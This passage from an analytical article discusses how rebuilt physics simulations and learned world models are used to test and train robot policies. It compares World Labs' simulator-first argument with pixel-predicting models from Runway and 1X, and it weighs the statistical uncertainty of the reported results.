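Results for the toy depended most on the fitted springs, while results for the rope and the block depended more on colour. Isaac Lab did badly partly because the team had to model the rope as a chain of rigid links. It also could not simulate the toy stably. Each policy had only 16 to 27 trials per task, so the correlations are uncertain.

This simulator still runs slowly after the scene has been rebuilt, producing 5 to 30 frames a second on one GPU, about the same as the Interactive World Simulator's 15. At 5 to 30 frames a second, 100 million steps would take 39 to 231 days. The simulator is well suited to testing policies, but reinforcement learning on that scale would need many GPUs.

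World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) extends the method to training. The company reports that policies trained entirely in rebuilt simulations ran on real robots for an hour without help in five tasks, including plugging in cables, moving test tubes and picking single pencils out of a pile. If each attempt took half a minute and none failed in that hour, the robot would have succeeded 120 times in a row, and its true failure rate would probably be below 2.5%. That would be far better than most of the real-robot results above, though a company can choose which runs to publish.

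World Labs tested each version of a policy for passing a cube between two robot arms in 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones. Half the real trials used familiar cube positions and half used unfamiliar ones. World Labs says the simulation ranked the policies as the real robot did, but it gives no correlation. The extra simulated trials make small differences easier to detect. A measured success rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points with the 50 real trials of either kind, compared with about 1.6 points with 1,000 simulated trials.

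World Labs uses Marble, its scene generator, to turn a 360-degree photograph into a scene for Isaac Sim, but a developer still has to add the robot, the objects it will handle, and the rules for judging success. A scan of the station would also leave out how the commuters behave. NVIDIA's *SimFoundry* automates more of the scene-building, and NVIDIA reports that policies trained on its simulated data worked on real robots and improved with a small amount of real data.

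### Whether the simulator matters most

World Labs set out the reasoning behind this work seven weeks before it bought SceniX, in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), which divides world models by what they produce. Renderers, such as Genie 3, produce pictures. Simulators produce the state of the scene, including its shapes and physical behaviour. Planners, such as world action models and vision-language-action models, produce actions.

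The company, co-founded by the computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, calls the simulator the linchpin. It argues that a picture is only a projection of the world, while geometry and physics are the world itself. A model that represents the world's state can compute both what a camera would see and what an action would do, but a model that only generates images or only chooses actions lacks the basis for the other tasks.

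This is a good argument about what information is sufficient, but it doesn't show that the state takes the least computation to predict, or that anyone can obtain it. The commuters' intentions are part of the station's state, and no scan records them. World Labs also admits that 3D data with physical labels is scarce, that a generated shape can look right but have the wrong scale, and that simulating several materials together takes far more computation than simulating one.

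World Labs' claim that renderers "cannot be trusted to design a building or train a robot" is too strong. Comma's driving policy and the robot arms in the Interactive World Simulator experiments both learned from generated video, although in narrow settings. SuperMimic's network also counts as a simulator under World Labs' definition, because it produces a state. The case for simulators is therefore compatible with using learned models, and World Labs expects one model eventually to do all three jobs.

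World Labs has a commercial interest in the middle category. Its Marble model generates 3D scenes with surfaces that a physics engine can use. The chipmaker AMD agreed in September to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion, as Oreskovic reported in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (2026).

*PolaRiS* (2025) describes a system, similar to SceniX's, for which the user scans the room, robot and objects. Companies whose models predict pixels directly say that robot makers can skip rebuilding the scene. Runway says its GWM-Robotics needs only starting images and can generate up to 30 seconds of video in real time. In the company's examples, a policy run in the model put a cube in a bowl and failed to move a water bottle, as it did on the real robot. 1X also reports a high correlation between test results in its learned world model and those on real robots.

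Starting from a picture takes even less authoring work than starting from a scan. But when a robot in a generated video drops a cup, the developer can't look up whether the cause was the grip, the friction or an error in the video. In a rebuilt scene, the developer can look up the grip and friction values, change one and run the same attempt again.
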